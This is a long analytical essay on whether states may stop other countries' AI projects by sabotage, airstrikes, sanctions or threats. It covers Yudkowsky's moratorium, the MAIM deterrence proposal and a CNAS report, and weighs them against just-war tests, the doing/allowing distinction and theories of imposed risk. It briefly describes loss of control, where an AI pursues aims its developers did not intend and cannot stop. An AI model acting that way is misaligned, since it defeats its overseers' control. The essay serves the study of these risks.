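# Stopping other countries' AI projects by force or pressure: restraint or imposed risk?

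## What is being proposed, and the terms needed to judge it

Governments have long used sabotage, air power and economic pressure to keep other states from acquiring dangerous weapons, especially nuclear weapons. Since about 2023, some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and security have discussed using the same means against foreign AI projects. They focus on projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In this report, a coercive measure is an act or threat meant to stop another party's AI project against that party's will, such as sabotage, a military strike, sanctions or a deterrent threat.

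Whether a government shows restraint by slowing AI depends partly on who bears the resulting losses and risks. People sometimes group stopping another country's AI project with pausing one's own because both reduce AI development, but the size of that reduction doesn't show who bears them. Suppose one government stops training its most capable models, while another disables a data centre (a building full of chips on which companies train and run AI) in a neighbouring country. The first gives up something of its own and leaves everyone else free to carry on. The second imposes losses and risks on other people: those who work at the data centre, those who would die if the neighbour retaliated, and those who were waiting for whatever the machines might have produced.

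### Three proposals

In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has argued for many years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, did not sign. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, an article for TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that the signatories understated the danger and asked for too little, though he thought a six-month pause was better than nothing. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt in which governments would "shut down all the large GPU clusters" (quoted in the technology news site Futurism), the groups of processors used to train large models. Governments would also cap the computing power anyone may use for a training run, lower the cap over the years, and make no exception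 for their own militaries. International agreements would keep the work from moving abroad.

An airstrike is the last step in this chain. Yudkowsky argued that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a large cluster, the other states should be willing to bomb the cluster, and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He also said allied nuclear states should make clear that they would run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs. People who retell the proposal tend to leave out that the states doing the bombing would already have closed their own clusters, and that the country they bombed might never have signed the agreement. Calling the strike "treaty enforcement" therefore makes it sound slightly more legitimate than it would be.

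In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took a different approach that does not ask any state to give up AI. They predict that a state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance through AI would sabotage the attempt rather than wait for the result. Since each side could do this to the other, each has a reason not to make the bid. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which no nuclear power dares strike first because retaliation would destroy it.

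Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattack and physical attack on data centres to broader hostilities, in which the threatened state attacks targets unrelated to AI. They want governments to tell one another in advance what the rungs are, to build AI facilities far from cities, and to let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Someone who thinks the whole scheme reckless could still favour remote siting, because it would save lives if a state did attack a data centre.

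IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims that much of the argument over MAIM has conflated. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The descriptive claim is that MAIM is already the default state of affairs. The normative claim is that states should work to make it likelier and more stable. Only the normative claim recommends anything, so one can accept that states would sabotage each other and still hold that they would be wrong to do it. The logic applies to any pair of rivals. IAPS takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and notes that Russia might have more reason than China to attack, because Russia has no other way to compete. As long as American companies are ahead, then, MAIM mainly concerns attacks on American projects, not American strikes on China. Whether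 such a standoff would hold is a separate question that belongs with the ethics of threats.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is the most recent of the three, and the press has reported its content the least consistently. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it on 27 August 2026. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, is deputy director of the center's Indo-Pacific Security Program and was a national security official under President Obama. He does not forecast whether AGI will arrive. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would alter the rivalry between the United States and China. His summary closes with nine recommendations, which include opening diplomatic channels with China and with allies on AI, and preparing to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. The recommendation that led to the inconsistent reporting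 calls for a "scenario exercise", a rehearsal on paper of when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI.

Within two weeks, headlines were describing the proposal differently. TechRadar's was *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The South China Morning Post's, as copied in the blogger ludditus's *Quick Luddite Notes*, was "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first". The headline of Futurism's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) was about considering strikes, but the description beneath it was about preparing drills. Bombing a data centre, considering whether to bomb it and rehearsing the decision are three different acts, and a critic needs a different argument against each.

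Passages that reporters quote from the body of the report show that Stokes does discuss bombing. As TechRadar quotes him, the options range from sabotage, by physical infiltration or cyberattack, to "kinetic attacks, meaning destroying things with missiles and bombs". He judges that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and he ranks bombing last, as the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, also reports that he urges the government to plan for strikes while warning that they are the most dangerous option. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare for a decision in which bombing is one of the options, but several headlines presented that preparation as the decision itself. TechRadar also reports that he suggests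 AGI is inevitable, but his stipulation does not go that far.

Still, the recommendation is more than a thought experiment. At an event on the report, in the passage that ludditus copied, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other bodies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. That assessment would be a step towards being able to act. Although a closed exercise coerces nobody, a public call for one may work a little like a threat, whatever its author intended. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers*, an opinion piece in a Chinese state-run newspaper, treated the report as open advocacy of strikes, likened such talk to terrorism, and warned that the ideas might become official policy as staff move between CNAS and the government.

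The idea was circulating well before Stokes. Mark Beall, a former US Defense Department official, warned in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025) that talk of solving the AGI problem by bombing data centres was taking hold in capitals around the world, and called it irresponsible. In December 2025 a commentary from CNAS (2025) described proposals ranging from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to military pre-emption, and urged humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history according to The Intercept (2026). But Iran was retaliating in a war already under way and was not trying to stop an AI project. The strikes prove that data centres are vulnerable, but they are a very weak precedent for attacking one in peacetime over what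 it might later produce.

### Two dangers

Why would anyone contemplate this? The writers give two reasons, and the two support different measures.

One is loss of control, in which developers build a system more capable than themselves, it pursues aims they did not intend, and they cannot stop it. Yudkowsky fears this regardless of who builds the system, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would be as deadly from a laboratory in California as from one in Beijing. A government that cites loss of control against a rival while continuing the same kind of work at home therefore owes an explanation. It may believe, for example, that its own developers are more careful, but then its case rests on that comparison rather than on the danger of superintelligence as such.

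The other is dominance, in which the developers keep control of their AI and the state behind them uses it to put every other state at its mercy. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, sets a high bar for this. The great nuclear powers deter one another because each could still retaliate after a first strike, an ability that strategists call second-strike capability. AGI would undermine this deterrence if it enabled one power to disable another's arsenal and so threaten a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation. Short of that, a state with superior AI would be richer and better armed than its rivals, but they could still deter it. Stokes is also cautious here, arguing in the CNAS summary that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance" because the state would have to put it to use at a reasonable cost, which would sometimes prove unworkable.

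Fear of dominance also applies to every side, including the citizens of the winning state. TechRadar asks whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres if an American government may bomb China's because it cannot trust China with AGI. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that even if the United States built superintelligence first and kept control of it, a coup, a corrupt official or a skilful hack could turn the country into an autocracy. The article adds that anyone who races because superintelligence would confer decisive military power must also accept that losing control of it would be a catastrophe. It argues that racing makes this more likely because governments in a hurry cut corners on safety.

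Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on both dangers, arguing that a rival's superintelligence threatens other states whether or not the rival controls it. Stokes lists loss of control among five ways AGI could alter the balance of power, but the exercise he recommends is about stopping China, and he advises the United States to keep competing. Of these writers, only Yudkowsky asks the states that would use force to give up the technology themselves. The proposals also differ in how advanced an AI must be to trigger action. Stokes defines AGI as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, which is well short of superintelligence, so a government that acted to stop AGI would be acting sooner, against a danger that was smaller or at least less certain.

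### Kinds of measure

Abstention means not developing a technology oneself, while leaving others free to develop it. A state abstains when it pauses its own training runs, and a company abstains when it shelves a model.

Risk imposition means exposing people to a chance of harm that they would not otherwise face and have not accepted. An airstrike on a nuclear-armed state imposes a risk of war on that state's people, on the attacker's own people and on most of their neighbours. Imposing a risk is not necessarily wrong, since drivers and airlines impose small risks on strangers every day. A company that builds an AI system it may be unable to control also imposes a risk on everyone alive, and the case for coercion starts from that risk.

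The remaining two terms classify uses of force by timing. Pre-emptive force is used against an attack that is about to happen. Preventive force is used against a danger that is expected later but is not yet imminent. The usual example is Israel's bombing in 1981 of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor still under construction. Writers on AI use the two terms loosely. The CNAS commentary uses "preemption" for a policy of ensuring that no one can build AGI at all, and Global Times says the Stokes report floats a "preemptive strike". Both would be preventive, because training a model in a data centre is not an attack about to happen, even if the finished model might one day make an attack possible. Most moral and legal traditions give far more room to pre-emption, so calling preventive force "pre-emptive" can make it seem more justified without any argument for it. The distinction may also be harder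 to draw for AI than for missiles or troops. Stokes allows that the emergence of AGI might be neither discrete nor observable, in which case no one could identify the moment at which the danger became imminent.

Abstention rules out the other three kinds. Risk imposition and force overlap. Every strike, preventive or pre-emptive, imposes risks on someone, and so do some measures that involve no force.

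The distinction between doing and allowing harm separates causing harm, such as pushing a man into a river, from failing to prevent it, such as not pulling him out. Forgone benefits are goods, such as earlier medical treatments, that people do not get because someone stopped or delayed a project. They are easy to overlook because the people who lose them seldom find out.

### The just-war tests and their order

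The just-war tests are conditions that philosophers and lawyers use to judge a resort to force, and they are much older than computing. A resort to force has to meet all of them, so a government thinking of destroying a data centre in a rival country could not make up for failing one test by doing well on another.

Just cause requires that the rival's project be a wrong or a threat of the kind that can warrant force. Right intention requires that the government act to remove that threat, not to win a lead for its own industry under that pretext. Legitimate authority requires that the decision come from a body entitled to make it. Necessity rules out force if less harmful means would work. A reasonable chance of success means that the strike must be likely enough to end the danger, and a strike that only drove the project underground would not end it. Proportionality forbids harm to people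 who are not liable if that harm is excessive relative to the harm averted.

In the technical sense used here, a person is liable if they have lost, through their own conduct, the right not to be harmed in a given way. A gunman who opens fire on a crowd is liable to be shot, but a family asleep in the next street is not liable to any harm. It is harder to say whether the engineers and night cleaners in a data centre are liable, and any count of the harm depends on the answer.

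The order of the questions matters because some depend on the answers to others. The first step is to classify the proposed measure, since withholding help from a project differs morally from attacking it. The next is to count the harms the measure would do, starting with the risk of war and the question of who is responsible for a war that the other side chooses to start, then the benefits that other people would lose. Just cause and right intention come next, and are considered together because both the just cause and the likely pretexts differ between the two dangers. Necessity and the chance of success follow. Proportionality comes after them because it weighs the harms already counted against a danger that the strike may or may not remove. Legitimate authority is the last of the six tests, because it hardly matters who would have ordered a strike that fails on its merits. Threats and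 sanctions come after all six because the tests were made for the use of force, and a government that only threatens to bomb, or only refuses to sell chips, has not yet used any.

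## Classifying the measure: withholding help, obstructing or attacking

A government that refuses to sell chips to a rival's AI project and one that bombs the project's data centre may both want the project to fail. Judging them by that aim alone would miss that refusing to sell withholds a government's own goods, while bombing destroys someone else's property.

Since the 1960s, philosophers have discussed this difference as the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing is the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. On this doctrine, a strike could still be right, but a benefit large enough to justify withholding help might be too small to justify an attack.

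### Why the aim does not settle the question

Philippa Foot, the British philosopher who started the modern debate, compared a tram driver with a judge. The driver can't stop his tram, but he can steer it from a track where five men are working to a track with only one. The judge faces rioters who will kill five hostages unless he executes someone for a crime. He doesn't know who did it, so he would have to frame an innocent man. Either choice would kill one person to save five, yet most people think the driver should steer and are appalled at the idea of the judge framing someone.

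Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, explains this by a difference in duties. A negative duty is a duty not to injure people, for instance by killing or robbing them, and a positive duty is a duty to aid them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would injure someone in order to aid others, and the duty not to interfere with people is generally stricter than the duty to help them. Foot adds that the duty not to injure people is also stricter than the duty to prevent others from injuring them.

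A government that wants to stop someone else's dangerous project by force resembles the judge, because it would injure some people to protect others from a danger it did not create. It could claim the driver's excuse only if it were building the same kind of system itself, but then it could stop its own project, unlike the driver, who has no brake.

Good intentions do not change the classification. Foot imagines a hospital that can save five patients by making a certain gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who cannot be moved. The doctors neither need nor intend his death, but Foot still thinks the case is quite unlike withholding a scarce drug from one patient to save five. A planner who says he is aiming only at the machines and would regret the deaths of the night shift is in the same position as the doctors. His intentions matter for the test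 of right intention, but the deaths would still be something he did.

### Whose resources the measure uses or damages

It helps to classify a measure by asking three questions about each harm separately. Whose resources does the measure use or damage? What would have happened if the government taking the measure had been absent? Does the harm come about through another person's choice? A single measure can do one harm and merely allow another, so any label for the whole measure is a summary.

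Ownership matters because a simpler test, whether the government acted or stood by, fails when someone stops giving help. Switching off a machine is an act, but it may be no more than ceasing to help. Foot counts both forbearing to prevent a harm and "enabling" it as allowing. By enabling, she means removing an obstacle that holds back a train of events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, her later papers contrast these with starting a harmful sequence and sustaining one that would otherwise have stopped, both of which are doing.

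Warren Quinn's *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) defends the view that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction, and classifies agency as positive or negative by the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. A rescuer who drives past a trapped man because he has two dying passengers is acting, but his driving matters to the trapped man only because it explains why he didn't stop. His most direct contribution is an inaction, so his agency is negative. It would be positive if he pushed a boulder onto the man. Quinn also allows for positive agency without any movement by the agent. In Quinn's view, a passenger who could stop a train, but lets it run over someone because he wants to arrive, has killed that person, since the train's movement serves his purpose. By the same reasoning, officials who watched their own sabotage software spread to a hospital, and let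 it run because halting it would also spare the target, would be harming the patients.

Quinn's account classifies every active removal of a protection as doing harm, even when the protection belongs to the person removing it. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (Woollard 2024) notes that Quinn suggested amending his account for such cases but never supplied the amendments. Foot's account, on the usual reading, has the opposite fault, because it never counts removing a protection as doing harm.

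Jeff McMahan's examples count against both. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, he looks for the criteria that separate killing from letting die when someone withdraws aid or protection. Suppose a man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter has set up a free-standing net below. An enemy who takes the net away kills the man, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, he lets the man die. According to Woollard, McMahan concluded from such cases that someone who removes a barrier merely allows harm if they provided the barrier and it either needs further contributions from them or is not yet working. Otherwise, they do harm.

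Some critics reply that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. Woollard answers with two cases in which the motive is the same. In both, a man takes a net from under a stranger who has jumped, because he needs it to save his wife from a nearby fire. If the net is his own, he is only refusing to let the stranger use it, but if it belongs to the stranger, he does the stranger harm.

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, builds a full account on this point. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, and a parked car stands in its way. Bob, who needs to reach a hospital after a poisonous snake bite, drives the car away, and the boulder hits Victor. Bob merely allowed the harm if the car was his, but he did the harm if it was Victor's, even though his actions were the same in both cases. The absence of a barrier is normally just a background condition of a harm, but it becomes part of the sequence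 of events that harms the victim when the barrier belonged to the victim. "Belonging" here is a moral notion that requires less than legal ownership. A thing belongs to someone who has a privileged say over its present use, so a car that Bob rents from a neutral third party is his while he rents it.

A state that declines to sell new chips is withholding its own property. If it sent a command to disable chips it had already sold, it would be doing harm on both McMahan's rule and Woollard's account, because the chips already work, need nothing more from the seller and belong to the buyer. Cutting off a rival's rented time on machines in the state's own territory is harder to classify. The machines run on the owner's electricity and upkeep, so on McMahan's rule the owner merely stops helping. On Woollard's account, the answer depends on whether the machines belong to the renter until the lease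 ends. Her remark about a neutral owner may not apply when the owner is also the one cutting off access. Breaking an unexpired lease seems closer to taking something than to withholding it, but a reader could reasonably disagree.

### What would have happened otherwise

Philosophers measure a harm against a baseline, the state of affairs used for comparison, but using the baseline to classify conduct can mistake allowing harm for doing it. Shelly Kagan, a critic of the distinction between the two, considers a test by which an agent does harm if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. He gives a counterexample. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The brother refuses and the younger son starves. Without the elder brother he would have inherited the throne, so by the test the new king does harm, though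 he has plainly only allowed it. The test could misclassify a refusal to sell chips in the same way. If the country that makes the best chips had never existed, another might have made them and sold them to everyone, so the test would count the refusal as doing harm, even though refusing to sell to a customer is not an attack.

The test can also excuse too much. In a case by Frances Howard-Snyder, which Woollard retells, an assassin called Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, stands ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died even if Sassan hadn't fired, but Sassan still killed him. Similarly, if a government shows that an ally would have bombed the same building a week later, it shows that its attack made less difference, not that the attack was an omission.

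The baseline should be used to measure how large a harm is, but even then the way people describe the harm can mislead them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between plans for a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the choice was between certainly saving 200 people and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certainty. When another group was told that under the same plans 400 people would certainly die or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would, 78 per cent chose the gamble. Similarly, if one official says that his country has "cut off" a rival's chips and a colleague says that it has "declined to supply" them, they may be talking about the same shipment, but the first is describing a loss and the second a gain that never came.

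Frances Kamm, a philosopher who defends the distinction, replies that doing and allowing should be judged against what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except where several causes would each have been enough to produce the outcome. That is a sensible starting point for AI measures, but nobody knows what would happen if a government left a rival's project alone. Supporters of a strike tend to compare it with a world destroyed by superintelligence, while opponents tend to compare it with one in which the project cures diseases. Both comparisons assume a disputed forecast. A fair comparison assigns a probability to each possible outcome, including one in which the project falls short of its owners' hopes.

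### Whether the harm passes through another person's choice

People do not usually say that an agent has done a harm if it came about wholly through someone else's independent decision. Woollard discusses two cases in which an agent still does the harm despite acting through another person. In one, which she takes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a servant unknowingly delivers poisoned food. The poisoner does the harm because it comes about through the servant's action but not through the servant's will. In the other, Elizabeth I orders the execution of Mary, Queen of Scots. A subordinate decides to obey, but he acts because Elizabeth told him to, so his will is not independent enough to stop the execution from counting as her act.

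The servant's case applies to sabotage. If a government secretly corrupts a rival's training run, the rival may put the damaged model to work in a hospital or a power grid. The rival chose to use the model without knowing about the fault, so the saboteur does whatever harm the fault causes. The order to the executioner is closer to what happens when a great power presses smaller states. A state that is persuaded not to sell chips makes its own decision, but one that gives in to a threat of ruinous tariffs decides much less independently, and the power that made the threat bears more responsibility for the result. Foot likewise denies that we may get a third person to inflict an injury that we may not inflict ourselves.

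Retaliation also depends on a choice by the rival's government. The attacker could easily foresee that choice, so it can't leave retaliation out when counting the risks of attacking, although how far it is responsible for the resulting war is a harder question.

### Five measures compared

The table applies the three questions to five measures, starting each time with the harm to the rival and the people working for it. "Withholding help" means declining to help someone else with one's own resources. "Obstructing" means keeping a rival from getting help that others would have given. "Attacking" means damaging the rival's property or injuring people.

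| Measure | Whose resources? | Another party's choice in between? | Classification | Where the theories differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing one's own project | One's own | No | Withholding help | If the pause shuts down a running service, it is doing for Quinn and allowing for the others |
| Refusing to sell one's own chips | One's own | No | Withholding help | Little over new sales; ending a lease early is open to dispute |
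| Pressing third countries not to sell theirs | The third countries' | Yes, though a heavy threat leaves little of it | Obstructing | Widely: doing, allowing or a category of its own |
| Corrupting a rival's training run | The rival's | No; the rival's unknowing use of the model does not count | Attacking | None over the damage itself |
| Destroying a rival's data centre | The rival's, and the bodies of the people inside | Not for the deaths on site; yes for retaliation | Attacking | None over those deaths; some over outsiders who lose benefits |

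The theories differ most over pressing third countries not to supply a rival. On Foot's account, keeping help from arriving looks like enabling, which is a form of allowing. On Quinn's, it looks like doing because the pressure is an action, unless the sellers' own choice breaks the connection between the pressure and the harm. Under McMahan's rule it also looks like doing, because the state blocking the help was never the one providing it. Woollard treats a third party's resource as the victim's if its provider intends the victim to use it. Stopping a shipment the rival has already ordered would then be worse than discouraging sales not yet agreed, which seems right.

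Other philosophers put such cases in a separate category. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthew Hanser calls this "preventing people from being saved" and thinks it worse than allowing harm when the resources the victim needs do not belong to the person preventing the rescue. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland hold that people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it. Obstruction therefore falls between withholding help and attacking, and how close it is to attacking depends mainly on how forceful the pressure is.

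The row on selling one's own chips simplifies real policy. Private companies make most advanced chips, and a government that restricts exports forbids those companies to sell. Unless the chips belong to the government in Woollard's sense, which is doubtful, the government is preventing a sale between a willing seller and a willing buyer. An ordinary export ban may therefore be closer to obstruction than governments suggest, though a state arguably has more say over its own companies' trade than over anyone else's.

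Bombing an AI project is the clearest example of a measure that can be classified in several ways. It does harm to a cleaner who dies in the building. A patient abroad who hoped for a medicine the project might have discovered is also worse off, but a theorist who treats every removal of a barrier as allowing harm could say the bomber only allowed that loss. The cleaner's death is enough to make the bombing an attack.

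### Does stopping a danger only remove a risk?

Supporters of coercion can challenge the classification by arguing that a project that might kill everyone already imposes a risk on everyone, and that whoever stops it only removes that risk. Similarly, a bystander who kicks aside a rock that someone else set rolling towards a crowd imposes nothing on the crowd.

A strike on an AI project may reduce the risk from that project, but it also creates a new one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a project carries a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that a strike would cut this to 2 per cent while creating a 1 per cent chance of a major war. The total risk would fall to about 3 per cent, but the government would still have imposed a new risk in order to reduce the existing one, and any deaths in the war would result from events it began. The net reduction would also be unevenly spread, because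 people who live beside the data centre would face far more than the average share of the new risk.

Kamm argues against judging such a strike only by the total risk, using a case reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto another track where there are also five. If removing a risk cancelled out imposing an equal one, it would make no difference what the bystander did, but clearly he must not turn the trolley. Many people think he may turn it if there is only one person on the other track, so a strike that replaced a large danger with a much smaller one might be permissible. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who devised the bystander's version of the case, came to believe 22 years later that he may not turn the trolley even then.

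Foot's own paper contains better support for a strike. In her example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, floodwater is rising behind him, and the people trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. If his head is inside the cave, he will drown with the rest, and Foot thinks it reasonable to use the dynamite because he will die anyway and the others need not. Someone certain that superintelligence would kill everyone could make the same argument about the people a strike would kill. This is probably the strongest argument available to Yudkowsky, since it works even if the strike counts as doing harm.

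This argument requires near certainty that the project would otherwise kill the strike's victims. If the project has a one-in-ten chance of destroying the world, there is a nine-in-ten chance that it would have left them alive, like the fat man in the version where his head is outside the cave and rescuers will eventually free him. Even if the catastrophe were certain, the strike would take the years its victims had left before it. Foot remarks that real life hardly ever supplies the certainties that philosophers assume. Her example is Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate their cabin boy because they expected to starve, and who were rescued soon afterwards.

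The claim that stopping a danger only removes a risk fits abstention much better. A government that closes its own dangerous project removes the risk the project posed without attacking anyone. Other people may lose out, and a rival may pull ahead, but those losses come from the government not using something that belongs to it.

### Objections to the distinction itself

Kagan argues that every attempt to state the difference between doing and allowing exactly fails. The test about the agent's existence fails in the case of the king's brother. If we ask instead what would have happened had the agent reacted differently, the distinction disappears. Maude would have lived had I not refused to save her from drowning, so letting her drown counts the same as drowning her. Woollard replies that these tests wrongly assume that anyone who does or allows a harm must make the difference to whether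 it happens. Sassan killed Victor, even though he made no difference to whether Victor died. Their failure is therefore a reason to look for the distinction in something other than what would have happened otherwise.

Bennett's objection is more troubling, because he clearly analyses what he calls the positive/negative distinction and then denies that it matters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, an agent is positively relevant to a harm if most of the ways he could have moved would not have led to it, and negatively relevant if most of them would. Pouring salt on a slug is positive, and failing to lift the slug out of a car's path is negative. Bennett thinks the number of alternatives obviously cannot matter morally, and that people condemn killing more than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid killing. That explanation fits AI measures quite well, since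 refraining from bombing a data centre takes no effort, whereas supplying a rival may cost a great deal.

In Quinn's counterexample, if a man called Henry stays perfectly still, dust will settle on a tiny circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Almost any movement would save Bill, so by Bennett's count Henry's stillness is positive, though most people would say that Henry only lets Bill die. Bennett can answer that such cases are too rare for our intuitions about them to be reliable. Woollard challenges Bennett more directly by arguing that the number of alternatives does matter morally. A rule that requires one specific act puts people's bodies or property at someone else's service, while a rule that only forbids one act leaves them free to do anything else. A ban on bombing leaves a state free to use its aircraft in almost any other way, whereas a duty to supply chips would determine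 how it uses its factories.

Woollard's positive case for the doctrine starts from Quinn's thought that a person has no real say over his own body if others may injure him whenever they gain more than he loses. Howard-Snyder objected that this supports having some special rights, but does not show why they should follow the line between doing and allowing rather than, say, protect the upper half of the body more than the lower. Woollard answers that a thing genuinely belongs to someone only if he has some protection both from what other people do to it and from demands that he use it for their needs. Constraints on doing harm provide the first protection, and permission to allow harm provides the second.

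This defence protects some things more strongly than others. Woollard holds that a person's authority over their body and mind is much weightier than their authority over other possessions. Corrupting a training run and killing an engineer both count as doing harm, but the killing needs a far stronger justification. A state or a company has no body, so the argument gives its hardware only the weaker protection that external property has.

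Readers who find none of these replies persuasive still have to weigh the harms on each side. Without the distinction, the people a strike would kill and the war it might start count as heavily as before, but people who die because a treatment came late now count equally. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* points out that morality would then be either far more permissive or far more demanding than most people suppose. A government would be allowed to bomb a data centre whenever it expected that to result in fewer deaths. It would also have to sell chips to its rival, or continue a project it wanted to pause, whenever that promised to save more lives. It could no longer defend a pause by pointing out that the project was its own.

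## The risk of war, and who is responsible for it

Most of the people endangered by a strike on an AI project live far from the data centre. If the bombed state has nuclear weapons and goes to war over the attack, people could die in countries that had no part in the dispute. A nurse in a small country between the two powers, for example, would have had no say in the project or the strike. If a war follows and kills her, the attacker will say that the other side chose to fight it. The attacker will say that nothing happened to her if no war follows. Philosophers have examined both replies, though mostly with cases about cars, stoves and vaccines.

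### When a risk wrongs someone who comes to no harm

A man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour wrongs her even if the chamber is empty and she sleeps through it. But a right against every risk one has not accepted would forbid too much, as Thomson shows in *Imposing Risks* (1986). Someone who lights a gas stove to make coffee exposes the neighbours to a tiny chance of dying in an explosion. If that violated their rights, so would driving to work, and nobody could lead an ordinary life. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. A theory of risk has to rule out the roulette while still allowing people to light their stoves.

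In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asks how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be before running that chance no longer violates them. He suggests that the threshold might be lower for graver harms, but finds nothing in the theory of natural rights that would set it. He also considers letting people run risks as long as they compensate anyone they harm. One problem is that people dread some harms even when they expect full compensation, so a society that permitted those harms would frighten many people who never suffered them.

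The nurse's case fits this objection closely. People would fear a nuclear war whether or not it happened, and after one there might be no court to award compensation and no treasury to pay it. Nozick also holds that people who are forbidden to do something merely risky deserve compensation if the ban puts them at a disadvantage. For example, someone who is barred from driving because of epilepsy has a claim to help with other transport. By that standard, a government that shuts down another country's AI project owes that country's people compensation, which proposals for strikes rarely mention.

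In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson starts from a provisional right not to be exposed to risk by others, rather than from a threshold of acceptable risk. Others may override this right only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition. A pedestrian bears some risk from other people's cars, but she may drive too, and she benefits from the food deliveries and ambulances that use the same roads.

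The nurse has no such arrangement with the state that orders the strike. Her country has no long-range bombers, so it couldn't use a rule allowing states to bomb the AI projects they fear. Supporters of the strike can answer that she benefits if the project really threatened her life. That is a serious answer, but Hansson requires a fair system as well as a benefit. An agreement that bound the great powers equally, and in which her government had a say, would come much closer to meeting his criterion than a strike by one power acting on its own assessment. Yudkowsky's treaty therefore has an advantage over a unilateral strike, though a smaller one if the state to be bombed never signed.

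John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that exposing someone to a risk can wrong her even if no harm follows, because it takes away safe options and so diminishes her autonomy. If someone lays traps across several paths in a wood, a walker who happens to take a clear path still had fewer safe routes than she thought. Similarly, a strike might make it unsafe for the nurse to work in the capital or live near the port, and she would have lost those options for those weeks even if the crisis passed. One objection is that a person who would have stayed at home anyway has lost very little. Oberdiek also defends a right only against unjustified risk, so applying his argument still requires judging whether the strike was justified.

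Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) offers a way to judge whether imposing a risk on people is justified. Contractualism, a theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, permits an act if nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind it. It compares individuals' complaints one at a time and does not add them up. Frick measures each complaint by the person's prospects before anyone knows who will suffer. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise a complete recovery. About a thousand children would probably die under the second vaccine, but it gives every child better prospects, so Frick thinks doctors may choose it.

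On this view, the nurse has no strong complaint if the strike lowers her own chance of dying, even though nobody consulted her. But a family living beside a naval base may face more danger after the strike, and the planner must compare that family's complaint with the strongest complaint any one person has against leaving the project alone. A slight gain in safety for each of several billion people does not outweigh a grave new risk to a few.

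Frick also requires each stage of an action to be justifiable at the time it is carried out. A lottery that picked people for lethal medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects before the draw, but afterwards the doctors would have to kill known individuals who had strong reason to object. Likewise, a policy of bombing dangerous projects could look acceptable when states adopt it, even if the later order to bomb a particular occupied building does not. And if, after a first exchange of fire, the attacker has to decide whether to fire again, the hopes that justified the original strike don't justify the second one.

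### The developer's risk

The nurse has not accepted the risk from the AI project either, and the company behind it can't excuse itself by saying that coffee drinkers impose risks too. If the risk is substantial, the company needs the same kind of justification as the attacker. It might argue that the technology will benefit her, for instance through better medicine. Hansson would then ask whether she will share in those benefits and whether people in her position had any say in the rules.

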